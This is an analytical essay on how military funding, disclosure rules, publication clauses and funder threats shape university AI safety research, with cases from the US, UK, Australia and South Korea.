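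Even with a complete list, readers would have to guess what the work was for. UCI computer scientists developed TIPPERS, a system that uses signals from around a building to locate people and estimate how full each floor is. It seeks permission before collecting personal information, and its full name includes "privacy-preserving". DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory paid $5.2 million for it. Anyone who found that award in a database would reasonably, and correctly, have taken it for research on protecting privacy. But in 2019 the system was on a Navy destroyer for a demonstration, and UCI's computing school has described its potential for "dynamically monitoring soldiers and their environment". The demonstration could not have been included in a record made when the money arrived, so a useful register would need updates for years afterwards.

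### What American spending data leave out

The US government publishes its awards on USAspending.gov, a website Congress required in 2006. According to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2023), the main recipient of a federal grant must report each subaward of $30,000 or more, unless its gross income the year before was under $300,000. This rule covers only subawards made by the main recipient. If a company passes grant money to a university, and the university passes some of it to a laboratory elsewhere, the laboratory does not have to be listed.

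GAO tested roughly six million records of grant subawards and found that 26 per cent of those unrelated to COVID-19 were probably duplicates. Other records lacked information or gave impossibly large sums, and the reporting system had few checks to catch such errors. Earlier the same year, GAO could not say definitively which awards had gone to certain entities in China, because the subaward data were too unreliable. A student reporter is unlikely to trace funds that auditors working for Congress could not. GAO later recorded that the Treasury had added warnings about the data to the website in March 2025. These tests covered only grants, and the error rate GAO found may not hold for subcontracts like the University of Pennsylvania's share of Kitware's award.

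USAspending.gov has also left out many "other transactions", the flexible agreements that DARPA offered as an alternative to ordinary contracts under ASIMOV. GAO's *USAspending.gov Data Completeness* identified more than $40 billion of them from fiscal years 2020 to 2022 that agencies had recorded elsewhere but not there. The law did not mention such agreements. The White House budget office advised agencies to report them anyway, but the Treasury, which runs the website, thought agencies should not. A senator's press release on Capitol Releases cites a later GAO figure of $77.5 billion in unreported Defense Department spending for fiscal years 2021 to 2025.

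The Stop Secret Spending Act should fix much of this. The president signed it on 11 September 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025* (2026). The act requires data on other transactions to be sent to the website automatically within three years, and it requires an annual report explaining what is still missing. Until then, whether the public can find an award may depend on the legal form the agency chooses for it.

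Awards that are disclosed appear late and with little context. Defense Department contract data become public only after 90 days, according to the Federal Procurement Data System's *DoD Data Availability*. GAO found award records worth over $1.2 trillion with no link to the financial data that show which account and programme funded them. For military research, the account can help a reader tell basic research from prototype development. The DoD Office of Inspector General warned that the department's submission for the last quarter of fiscal year 2020 "cannot be fully relied upon".

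### Asking a British university

In Britain, anyone can ask a university for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The University of East Anglia answered two requests from the same person in 2025, and the answers differed largely because of how the university filed its records.

The first request was for the titles, partners, dates and value of research projects with arms companies since 2017. It named 23 organisations, including the Ministry of Defence and its research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The University of East Anglia confirmed that it held the information but declined to provide it (*FOI_25-149 Research funded by arms trade companies*, 2025). A university may refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £450, which the rules treat as 18 hours of work. East Anglia had no central record of where the information was. It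 had more than 55,000 files on postgraduate research that might be relevant, and checking them at one minute each would take 916 hours.

At that rate, 18 hours is enough for 1,080 files, or about 2 per cent of the total. The university had a fair point, because the request was extremely broad. But the limit perversely protects universities with poor records from scrutiny, because one with no index of its funders can refuse a question that a better-organised university would have to answer.

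The University of East Anglia suggested asking only for what its Research and Innovation Services held, and the requester did so. In its second answer, *FOI_25-166 Defence and security funded research* (2025), the university supplied an appendix of results but withheld some information because releasing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over. It would neither confirm nor deny that it held this information, although four weeks earlier it had confirmed that it held the information as a whole. The answers are consistent if the refusal covers only particular items, but the requester cannot tell how many projects are missing from the appendix.

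The university cited its contractual duties to third parties. So a confidentiality clause that a company requests and a university accepts, perhaps without much thought, can later block a public request for information. Narrower requests are more likely to be answered, but people can only make them if they already know something about the project. British universities didn't fully answer any of the UNA-UK investigators' requests either.

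### The lists that universities choose to publish

A university can avoid disputes over military money by publishing a list of its defence-funded research. *Degrees of Defence* (Stanley, 2025), written for the campaign group SafeGround, found no public central database of such research in Australia. The money passes through research groups, innovation hubs and state-based networks that are difficult to trace. In 2023, with no public register for anyone to check, the University of Melbourne had to deny having a $13 million partnership with Lockheed Martin, while admitting that it had received $3.5 million.

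The University of Sydney's *Current defence and security research collaborations* lists the funder and title of each project. It has 20 different projects (one appears twice), and about a third are medical, on subjects such as prostate cancer and burns. Sydney gives no amounts, and no dates except those in titles. Titles often give little information about the research. The US Office of Naval Research is funding "Understanding Deep Learning-based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting", which could be AI safety research into when software that identifies radio transmitters goes wrong, or research into how to identify more transmitters. The New South Wales Department of Industry is funding "The Architecture of Indiscernibility", whose subject is unclear from the title. In early October 2026 the page gave its last update as 4 November 2026, so it is hard to tell how current the list is.

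The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) organises its list by partner, including the Department of Defence, the shipbuilder Navantia and the defence company Thales, and links to overviews of the research projects. The list is shorter than Sydney's, but a reader can learn more about each entry. It also includes scholarships and a mentoring scheme, which a list of research projects would miss. But UTS counts a research partnership only if a project was under way when it published the page, so the list leaves out finished work, although anyone investigating a weapon that enters service in 2030 would want to see the projects of 2024.

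The University of Manchester, in Britain, also says on its defence web page that it is committed to transparency. The page describes the kinds of defence research the university does, the laws it follows, and an oversight group that decides case by case which research partners to accept. It does not list any research projects, funders or sums. The university does publish the names of the companies it invests in, and its careers service lets students filter employers by sector, so students can look up which arms companies it owns shares in and which are hiring, but not which fund its research.

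Of the three approaches, Sydney's is the best for discovering that a project exists, and UTS's is the best for finding out what it involves. Combining them would take little work. Neither university discloses how much money is involved or whether the funder can block publication. For safety research, the funder's power to block publication matters more than the amount, because an unwelcome result may be the most valuable one.

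### Permission to publish

A published paper usually describes a project far better than a spending record or a title, provided the researchers are free to publish. In American defence contracts, that freedom often depends on a clause known as DFARS 252.204-7000, after the Defense Department's supplement to the federal procurement rules. Under *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016), a contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract, or about any related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation. There are three exceptions:

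- The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, has approved the release in writing.
- The information is already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research.

Read literally, the clause covers the existence of the funding as well as the results. A contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the planned release and identify the information, medium and purpose. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's reply, lists no grounds for refusal and provides no right of appeal.

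The main contractor must put a similar requirement into its subcontracts, and subcontractors must send their requests through the main contractor, which is awkward for safety research. If a university tests a company's drone as that company's subcontractor and finds that the drone cannot recognise civilians, the university has to tell the company exactly what it wants to publish before the government official receives the request. The company has no formal veto under the clause, but it has plenty of time to argue against publication.

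Projects that qualify for the fundamental research exception avoid these problems. To qualify, a project must involve no "covered defense information", a category that includes sensitive technical data with military uses. A laboratory that accepts one controlled data set halfway through a project may therefore lose its freedom to publish. The contracting office must also have scoped and negotiated the work with the contractor and with whoever is doing the research. A university should settle all this before it signs the contract.

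Contracting officers have some discretion over whether to use the clause. The Pentagon reissued the relevant rules in June 2026 as *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (Office of the Assistant Secretary of War, 2026). Officers are to include the clause when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". An officer could say that of almost any test of a military system, and including the clause is safer for the officer's career. The Office replaced this version in July, chiefly because of a court order about the Chinese company Alibaba and a change in cybersecurity certification.

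The clause can also appear outside ordinary contracts. Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* repeats it almost word for word but replaces the contracting officer with an "Agreement Officer", which suggests that the agreement is an "other transaction".

None of this shows that officials routinely suppress bad news. The Kitware team, for example, got approval to publish its unflattering drone results. But readers cannot see the papers that officials refuse to approve, so the published literature does not show how often that happens.

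### The Oxford project

From June 2025 to February 2026, Dstl funded a University of Oxford project on the ethical governance of military AI. The project's web page, the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Ethics of AI in Defence*, has a funding acknowledgement that ends, oddly, with "This document is supplied in confidence to the Authority" and a reference number. "The Authority" is the usual term in British defence contracts for the ministry as customer.

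The page is public, so the confidentiality notice must refer to something else. Most likely, somebody copied the acknowledgement and the notice together from a report to Dstl. If so, the researchers gave their funder at least one document in confidence. This doesn't show that they were prevented from publishing anything they wanted to, since the document may have been an early draft of what they published later.

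The project's researchers did publish substantial work. In *Seven Barriers to The Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Toffert, Klotz and colleagues (2026) ask why armed forces keep adopting ethical principles for AI but failing to put them into practice. Four of the five researchers also appear in the project's funding notice, so the paper almost certainly came out of the project. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI ethics in defence faces a paradox* (2026) summarises the argument. After analysing more than 1,000 publications, Toffert and colleagues identify seven barriers, including vague concepts, strategic pressures, and shortages of skills and dedicated funding. They argue that the barriers reinforce one another, so removing one shifts the pressure to the next. They want ethical oversight throughout the life of an AI system, not added at the end to satisfy a rule.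 A defence ministry could easily take this as criticism, but Dstl's funding did not prevent the paper's publication.

The project's second phase is harder to trace. According to the project page, it produced a framework for handling friction between "defence necessity and ethical principles", and policies to accompany it. The page gives no published text for either and doesn't state the size of the award. The framework may yet appear, since the project ended only in February and journals are slow. Outsiders would most want to check this part because it would show how far the researchers think principles should give way to military need. Dstl might refuse a Freedom of Information request for the confidential document under the same exemption for confidences that East Anglia used.

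Another Dstl collaboration has a similar gap. It produced a public online tool to help military AI teams discuss ethics, but the tool refers throughout to a Ministry of Defence risk-assessment toolkit that the public cannot see, according to the tool's *Supporting Resources* page. Outsiders therefore cannot check the tool's discussion cards against the toolkit.

### The case for secrecy

The case for secrecy is stronger for safety research than for most research, because its results are often lists of weaknesses. An enemy could use them to print a sticker that makes a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus, or to wait for fog thick enough that a particular drone loses sight of a vehicle. If the system is already in service, publishing the fault before anyone has fixed it could get soldiers killed, and civilians too if the drone hits the wrong vehicle.

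Spending records can also be revealing, because many contracts taken together may show what an agency is worried about, even though a single contract rarely gives much away. When USAspending.gov was new, several defence intelligence agencies withheld their unclassified contracts from it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intel Agencies to Withhold Contract Info from Public Database*. The agencies argued that publishing them could create an operational security vulnerability.

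Universities also have reasons to withhold information. Sydney says it limits what it releases to protect the privacy, health and safety of its staff and students, which is understandable given campus disputes over military research. Companies may also refuse to let independent researchers test their products if every result becomes public, and a confidential test that leads a company to fix its drone is better than no test.

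These arguments justify withholding particular details, often only for a time, but not hiding a university project's existence, which military body ultimately pays for it, how much it pays or who can block publication. An enemy gains almost nothing from learning that the US Army has paid a university $500,000 to study whether soldiers trust robots. The intelligence agencies' argument is also much weaker for a university laboratory, whose staff and earlier papers are already online. The 90-day delay in disclosing American defence contracts is a sensible compromise because it protects current operations and still lets the public see the contracts. Researchers could treat their findings the same way, by reporting that a type of system failed a type of test and withholding the exact conditions until someone has fixed the fault.

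### Who reads the records, and who acts?

Sometimes disclosure gets as far as the fourth step. The campaign group Drone Wars UK used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain minutes of the Ministry of Defence's own ethics advisory panel on AI. The group's *Military AI* (2023) reported that the ministry's ethical guidance for staff on AI projects was still only a draft, although officials had repeatedly stressed the need to focus on implementing AI programmes. The ministry has since produced a rulebook on dependable AI, but the public cannot see its second part, the toolkit. Officials might have produced the rulebook just as quickly without the disclosure.

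The last step failed at Irvine. The student newspaper obtained and published the figures, but two deans did not respond to its questions, and a student activist complained that the university preferred containing protests to listening. Nobody had to respond, because the newspaper had not found any broken rules.

Disclosure worked better at Duke. The university investigated the DukeMTMC recordings after press coverage, and it had clear grounds to act because the researchers had broken the terms of their ethics approval. Disclosure also worked for the US government's own spending data, where auditors reported a specific gap to the people who could close it. GAO told Congress in November 2023 that agencies were leaving out other transaction agreements, and Congress changed the law less than three years later.

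Publicity therefore helps most when it exposes a breach of an existing rule or informs someone who can make a new one. Most military-funded safety research breaks no rule, and even a reader who knows everything about a lawful project can do little except object to it. A university could at least name an official who must reply in writing to questions about any project on its list. UTS invites enquiries about its defence partnerships but does not promise a reply.

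## What happens when a funder withdraws or threatens to?

The deans at Irvine did not answer a student newspaper's questions, but few universities can ignore a letter from a research funder. Sometimes the funder only has to hint that it might stop the money. Since 2021, funders have stopped or threatened to stop funding an Australian team studying the ethics of military robots, Britain's national AI institute, and 30 American universities. None gave the ethics of the research as its reason.

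### When a threat has force

A funder's power over an institution depends on how much of the budget it supplies and how easily the institution could find the money elsewhere. A simple measure combines the two:

net loss = funder's share of the budget × (1 − fraction replaceable)

Suppose a military supplies 15 per cent of a computer science department's budget, and civilian grants could replace half of that. If the military withdrew, the department would lose 7.5 per cent of its budget (0.15 × 0.5) and might have to leave a few posts empty. Now suppose an independent institute gets 60 per cent of its budget from the military and could replace only a fifth of that money. It would lose 48 per cent of its budget (0.60 × 0.8) and would have to shrink by about half or close. The institute's military share is four times the department's, but its net loss is more than six times as large.

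The result also depends on whose budget is counted. A contract worth $800,000 a year is 0.08 per cent of a $1 billion university budget, but it is the entire budget of a small research group with no other funding. A university president may therefore be unconcerned by a threat that frightens the researchers, and they may reasonably doubt that the president will fight for them.

Advance notice of a withdrawal also matters, because a team with more time can replace more of the lost funding. A funding competition like ASIMOV's takes months, so even a team that wins the next one it enters needs savings to last until the money arrives.

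The measure gives the size of the loss but not its likelihood. If the institute in the example sees a one-in-ten chance that the military will leave, its expected loss is 4.8 per cent of its budget, so it should refuse any demand that would cost it more than that. Few boards would reason this way, because losing the funder could close the institute. A funder that provides a large share of the budget can therefore get its way without withdrawing any money.

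### The Canberra contract

Australia's Defence Department set up the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre to develop military robots with universities and with companies such as Boeing. In 2019 the centre began funding a five-year programme on the ethics and law of these machines. According to the University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019), the programme was worth A$9 million and was the world's biggest investment in understanding the social side of military robotics. Rain Liivoja of Queensland's law school and Jai Galliott of UNSW Canberra led it. UNSW's part, on ethics, was worth A$4 million.

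Galliott said at the launch that people and machines could hardly work together without first understanding the values of the people who would use the machines. The Canberra researchers asked trainee officers how willing they would be to deploy in a team with robots on a combat mission, in several scenarios where the machines had different amounts of independence.

Most of the trainees were "unwilling" or "somewhat unwilling" to serve alongside the most independent lethal machine, according to The Canberra Times. The main reason, which 80 per cent of them gave, was the safety of such machines in battle. The newspaper put the number surveyed at 8,000, which seems very high for trainee officers at the military colleges of one city. Such a survey also measures how people expect to feel about a machine they have never used, and officers mostly deploy with whatever equipment they get. But the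 question was sensible, and the answer was useful to anyone who wanted soldiers to trust robots, because it suggested that reliability was the obstacle.

The contract ended on 12 February 2021, three years early. If UNSW had been spending the $4 million evenly, about $2.4 million remained.

UNSW and the Defence Department gave consistent accounts of the contract's end, but neither gave a reason for it. UNSW said that it and the centre had "mutually agreed to terminate the contract", and the Defence Department said it was aware of the mutual agreement. The researchers declined to comment.

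Everything else about the dispute comes from people The Canberra Times did not name. One person familiar with the matter said that someone had made a formal complaint about attempts to limit academic freedom, and that the contract ended afterwards. The newspaper also reported that the academics resented what they saw as attempts to control the research and its results, that the cadet survey was one source of friction, and that there were personality clashes.

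The newspaper's evidence therefore doesn't establish its opening claim that the government had cancelled the contract. The complaint may have led the centre to push UNSW out. UNSW may equally have decided that it could not work under the centre's conditions, which would be closer to a recipient's refusal than a funder's withdrawal. Or the two groups may have stopped getting on. The text of the complaint and the termination agreement would settle most of this.

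If the centre did want to suppress the survey, it failed, because the researchers had already published results in academic journals. Ending the contract could still have influenced later work. A team that loses its contract after an unwelcome survey doesn't run the next one, and other teams with military contracts may choose their questions more carefully. They might do this even if the centre had an innocent reason for ending the contract, as long as they believed it wanted to suppress the survey.

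Defence said afterwards that the ethics of military AI remained a priority, but did not say who would do the work. The legal research seems to have continued, since the University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems* gives the programme's dates as January 2019 to June 2024. UNSW Canberra found another military funder for research on the ethics of autonomous weapons in 2024, when DARPA awarded it an ASIMOV contract. That was nearly four years later, too late to help anyone whose salary had depended on the first contract.

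### A letter to the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is a charity, but the British government pays for most of what it does. In May 2024 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a civilian funding body, awarded it £100 million over five years. In the first year, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), this core grant provided £17.8 million of its £49.0 million total income. Another £14.4 million came through a trading subsidiary that sells work to defence and security bodies.

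The core grant was thus about 36 per cent of income. If the institute could have replaced a quarter of it, the net loss would have been 27 per cent of income. That figure understates the danger, because the core grant covered running costs, including rent at the British Library, and most of the institute's other grants came with restrictions on how to spend them. The institute had £11.1 million in free reserves, enough for about seven months of operating costs on its own planning figures, and had just run a deficit of £9.2 million. It also could not easily have turned to other parts of the state, because it already depended on government for most of its income. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* lists £24.16 million in government grants and £12.94 million in government contracts for the same year, together 76 per cent of income.

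In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's chair, Douglas Gurr. The institute's research had concentrated on the environment, health and national security. Kyle wanted it to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning those a country can use without depending on foreign suppliers. The institute would have to reorient its work outside defence to support these priorities, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. Kyle also suggested replacing the institute's leadership.

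Kyle's words about money were milder than the reaction to them. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* quoted his letter as saying that the institute should continue to get the funding it needed to carry out its reforms. But further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter, and the longer-term funding could be reviewed the following year. The BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* reported that staff members told the Charity Commission in August that the £100 million was now at risk and that losing it could bring the institute down. The BBC itself wrote that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding, while Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported the threat as an allegation by employees.

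Kyle made the money conditional, and any sensible recipient in the institute's position would have read that as a threat. But he did not say he would cancel the current grant. Midway reviews were normal for EPSRC core funding, so he was partly giving a new purpose to a review that was coming anyway.

The institute's leaders replied publicly on 15 August that they would "step up" defence work and build closer relationships with defence and security bodies at executive and board level. The board asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, how the institute could best support the government's ambitions in this area. The institute also announced a programme to protect power grids, water systems and transport from cyber attacks.

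The dates do not support Computer Weekly's claim that Kyle was also responsible for the closure of 78 research projects. Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, said in April 2025, three months before the letter, that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward. The Alan Turing Institute traces the closures to an independent review in 2023 and to conditions that EPSRC set after it. The institute says it had learned over ten years that it was spreading itself over too many projects. So the funder that helped to bring about the closures was EPSRC, and its reasons initially had little to do with putting defence first.

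The leadership changed almost completely within a year. Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, who directed a successful programme on AI in the public sector, left in July 2025. The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in August and announced it in September, saying the reforms were nearly complete and it was the right time for someone new. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported that the Charity Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case after the staff complaint. Gurr left in the spring of 2026 to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, and George Williamson became chief executive in May, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. Kyle got the new leadership he had suggested, but Innes was already under pressure from staff. At the end of 2024, 93 of them had signed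 a letter of no confidence.

Kyle had moved to another post by September 2025. The policy stayed, and nobody found out whether he would have acted on the letter.

On paper, the institute had just become more independent. Its members are EPSRC and five universities, and each may nominate a trustee. Rules adopted in 2024 require at least as many independent trustees as member nominees, and give the casting vote to the chair, who is also independent. Sally Radwan's appointment on 16 June 2025, weeks before Kyle wrote, made the two groups equal in number. The trustees' legal duty was to advance education for the public benefit, not to carry out a minister's wishes. But defence research can plausibly advance education in data science, and letting the charity go bankrupt would not serve that purpose.

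### Value for money

The government had a reasonable case for intervening. A panel reporting through EPSRC (2024) found strong evidence of high-quality research but also found that the institute's governance needed to change. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported that the panel thought the governance was holding the institute back as a national centre. A national institute with £100 million of public money should do something that a good university department could not do alone, and 104 separate projects were not an obvious way to do that. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) was harsher, citing critics who said the institute had failed to prepare the government for major developments in AI. It dismissed the complainants as people whose projects had been cut.

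UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes EPSRC, published another review over the Easter weekend of 2026. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* again praised the science but found strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The panel called for a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. It also wanted clearer governance, the return of outside scientific advice and scrutiny, and more say for the institute's main partners and users, including seats on the board.

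These findings justify reform much better than they justify a turn to defence. A badly run institute that works on hospitals could improve that work instead of changing its subject. The minister and the review panel both thought the country most needed the institute to work on national security. That is a legitimate political judgement, but an audit of the accounts would not establish it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, made a similar point in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. He objected to using defence research as "cover for broader institutional failure", not to the research itself.

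It is also unclear how anyone was measuring the institute's value. In September 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's assessment of the institute against the terms of its grant, including its performance indicators. In his answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), Lord Vallance said the institute had made progress and needed to move away from a broad portfolio, but he gave no indicators. Seven months later, UKRI's panel recommended that the institute and EPSRC agree on a framework for value for money, which suggests they did not yet have an adequate one.

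Staff members agreed with the government on some points. Their complaint, submitted anonymously for fear of retaliation, accused the institute's leaders of misusing public funds, failing to deliver, and presiding over a culture of fear. But they objected that Kyle's letter had set off a "crisis in governance" at an institution that already had many problems. Academics outside the institute worried more about the research. Harin Sellahewa, professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, said in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) that a narrow focus would exclude many researchers, and that people might stop seeing the institute as the national institute for AI.

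The pressure affected which subjects the institute would study. No public evidence suggests that a minister changed a finding. A researcher on a new cyber-defence project may be completely free to publish, and so may never notice that a colleague's study of AI in welfare offices didn't get funded.

The institute kept some freedom over its research by defining security broadly. In October 2026, Williamson told The Guardian that climate problems were part of national security, according to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*. He also planned work on weather forecasting, agriculture and disinformation. Weather researchers can work under that definition, provided the next minister also accepts it.

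UKRI had asked for a plan by September 2026 and promised an independent assessment of it. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress". By the funder's own standard, the pressure was working. But a value-for-money score will not show whether the country gained more from the new defence research than it lost elsewhere unless someone also counts the work that stopped.

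### Thirty American universities

The Pentagon was much blunter. On 17 August 2026 it ordered 30 universities to audit their ties to "foreign entities of concern" and report back by 31 August. Their eligibility for future federal research funding was at risk, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026). The Pentagon did not publish the letters but said that each university had to do three things:

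- audit all the foreign collaborations identified;
- assess whether any sensitive or export-controlled research might be exposed;
- reduce the risks, which included ending "problematic" partnerships.

The audit covered the foreign institutions on the 1286 List and organisations that the department linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes, the language and culture centres backed by the Chinese government. The list, named after a section of a 2018 defence law, has 130 institutions, most of them in China and the rest in Russia and Iran. A revision in July 2026 had added some prominent civilian universities. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without giving any evidence.

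Part of the demand rested on existing law. Congress had already barred the department from funding fundamental research that a university conducts with a listed institution or its employees. An assistant secretary can waive the bar case by case, but only in the interests of national security. An American professor may therefore be free to publish a Pentagon-funded study of how stickers fool image classifiers, but not to write it with a colleague at a listed Chinese university.

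In October the department announced that all 30 universities had dealt with their ties to listed entities, in a release republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The department counted "more than 80 termination-related actions", or nearly three per university. That phrase could cover both closing a joint laboratory and cancelling an exchange agreement unused for years. The department praised seven universities, including Penn State and Virginia Tech, for going "above and beyond". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that institutions that failed to meet the standards would not get taxpayers' money.

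All thirty complied within a few weeks, which is unsurprising given the leverage measure, because no exchange agreement is worth the funding at stake. If Carnegie Mellon could replace only a tenth of the 42 per cent of its research money that comes from the Defense Department, it would lose almost 38 per cent of its research money. A ban that also covered other federal agencies would cost it more and leave fewer places to look for replacement funding.

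Some of the universities also ended relationships with organisations that were not on the list, as a precaution. This was rational for each university, because ending a partnership needlessly does it little harm, while keeping one it should have ended might do it a great deal. But the people at the partner organisations had broken no rule, and the American researchers who worked with them had not necessarily broken one either.

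The security concern is real, since Chinese military academies used Duke's recordings of its students. But the recordings were on a public website, and an audit of partnerships would not have found a stranger who downloaded them. The Pentagon can therefore make universities cut dozens of formal ties and still leave such data open to download.

### Penalties in biological research

US rules on dangerous biological research make the loss of funds part of a review procedure. A 2024 policy from the White House science office covers research that could give someone the means to do serious harm, known as "dual use research of concern", and research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The researcher first checks a proposal against lists of biological agents and types of experiment. A university committee, called an institutional review entity, then decides whether the researcher has classified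 it correctly. If the work falls under the policy, the university and the funding agency must agree on a plan to reduce the risks. Proposals in the most dangerous category also go to the agency's parent department.

A university that breaks the rules can lose funding for the project involved and for its other life-science research. The risk to other funding gives researchers elsewhere in the university a reason to care whether the laboratory complies.

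President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. He gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and told agencies to add tougher terms to their grants and contracts. A recipient who violates the order can lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. An agency can also hold an employer responsible for a researcher's violation. Because the order called for a new policy, a university should check the terms of its current awards rather than rely on the 2024 procedure.

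A medical school that gets half its research budget from federal life-science grants, and could replace a tenth of that money, would lose 45 per cent of its research budget in each year of a five-year loss of funding. It would also lose the staff who know how to win the grants back.

This model is attractive for military AI because people can read the rule before they risk a penalty for breaking it. A virologist can look up whether a virus is on the list, whereas the Turing's trustees had to work out what would satisfy Kyle's "vision". The university's committee also sees the proposal first, so people who know the laboratory are involved from the start.

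It would be hard to write such a list for AI. A reviewer can check which pathogen a lab keeps, but the same method for keeping a model obedient could be used in a hospital scheduler or a targeting system. The Pentagon also has less reason to punish a university for helping to build dangerous things than the National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of the biological research and does not want anyone to release an enhanced virus, because the Pentagon wants to use many of the weapons that its safety research concerns.

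Threatening to withdraw funding can also discourage universities from reporting their own mistakes, and this weakness would carry over to AI. A university that reports a mistake may give the government a reason to cut its funds. If reporting a mistake is punished almost as heavily as hiding it, some people will keep quiet. Duke's ethics board didn't know that the university's researchers had gone outdoors, and a five-year funding ban would have been unlikely to make them more willing to tell the board.

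### Could the same pressure serve ethical ends?

Threatening to withdraw funding could improve military-funded safety research, but only if funders had different reasons for making the threat. A funder mostly punishes the failures it cares about. DARPA can drop an ASIMOV contractor for missing a target on coverage or repeatability, but nothing in that arrangement would penalise DARPA for blocking a paper showing that a drone cannot recognise civilians.

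Congress could change this because it supplies nearly all of the Pentagon's budget. The Pentagon has almost nowhere else to get the money, so on the leverage measure its net loss would be close to the full amount Congress withheld. Congress has already restricted research spending because of a feature of the project, when it banned work with listed foreign institutions. It could similarly bar the Pentagon from funding university safety research under contracts that let officials suppress unclassified results indefinitely. Officials could still delay publication while someone fixed a dangerous fault. To waive the rule, a named official would have to give reasons, and the Pentagon would have to report each waiver.

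Although this modest rule wouldn't decide whether anyone should build autonomous weapons, it avoids the main faults of the three cases. Both sides would know what was forbidden before they signed. The penalty would fall on the body that wanted the secrecy rather than on a doctoral student. The rule would also concern one clause in a contract, which is much easier to check than whether an institute has delivered a minister's vision.

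A broader rule might do damage. Suppose Congress told universities that they would lose all federal funding if any of their military projects contributed to an unlawful attack. University lawyers would probably respond as they did to the audits, by cutting anything that looked doubtful, and tests of targeting systems would look very doubtful. The university might drop a study of whether a drone can detect children and keep one on better batteries, which would let the drone fly further without making it safer.

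Researchers also need protection from sudden withdrawal, whatever the motive. A contract could require a funder that leaves early to pay salaries for, say, another nine months, and to let the team publish what it has already found. The nine months' pay would improve the team's position on the measure, the fraction that it can replace, by giving it time to apply for other funding. If the Canberra contract had worked like this, the centre could still have withdrawn, but the researchers would have had less to fear from making a complaint. Because the arrangement costs the funder money, universities would have to insist on it together, or the contract would go to one that didn't.

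Disputes about why a funder left also need an outside judge. At present, the funder ends the contract and both sides issue a brief statement saying the decision was mutual. A university could require an outside panel to investigate any termination that follows a complaint about academic freedom, and to publish its conclusion even if it must leave out some of the evidence. In the Canberra case, the panel would only have had to read the complaint, ask the centre for its reasons and compare the dates.

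A civilian funder, such as a research council or a charity, could end its support for a laboratory that took on military AI work it found unacceptable. But the government of the day can set the priorities for civilian funding, and these may favour military work. A civilian minister, with a civilian research council's grant behind him, pushed the Turing towards defence.

The 2021 regulation for Horizon Europe, the EU's civilian research programme, requires the projects it funds to focus exclusively on civil applications. This keeps the money out of openly military projects, but it doesn't restrict a laboratory's other work. A robotics group can take Horizon money for a rescue drone and defence money for a reconnaissance drone, using the same staff and much of the same software.

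Funders can also protect research by continuing to pay for it. When the Turing's leaders promised to do more for defence, they said they would continue environmental and health research where it served the government's aims "and the interests of our philanthropic and private funders". Those funders were paying for work that the minister had put second, so the institute had a financial reason to continue it even without a threat to withdraw. A charity that wants independent tests of military AI could do the same by paying for part of them, on condition that the results are published.

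## What happens when universities or their partners refuse military money?

Researchers have to find new money when a funder withdraws, but a funder that is refused still has its money and can look for someone else to do the work. A refusal can stop a project, push the funder into offering better terms, or send the work to another team. The outcome depends mostly on whether the funder would struggle to find the refusers' skills elsewhere.

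### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Fortune (2018) cited Korean press reports that the centre would write software for "AI-based" missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. According to IFLScience's *AI Researchers Sign Open Letter Calling for Boycott of South Korean University*, KAIST's own announcement, which later disappeared from the web, listed an unmanned submarine and AI-based "command and decision systems".

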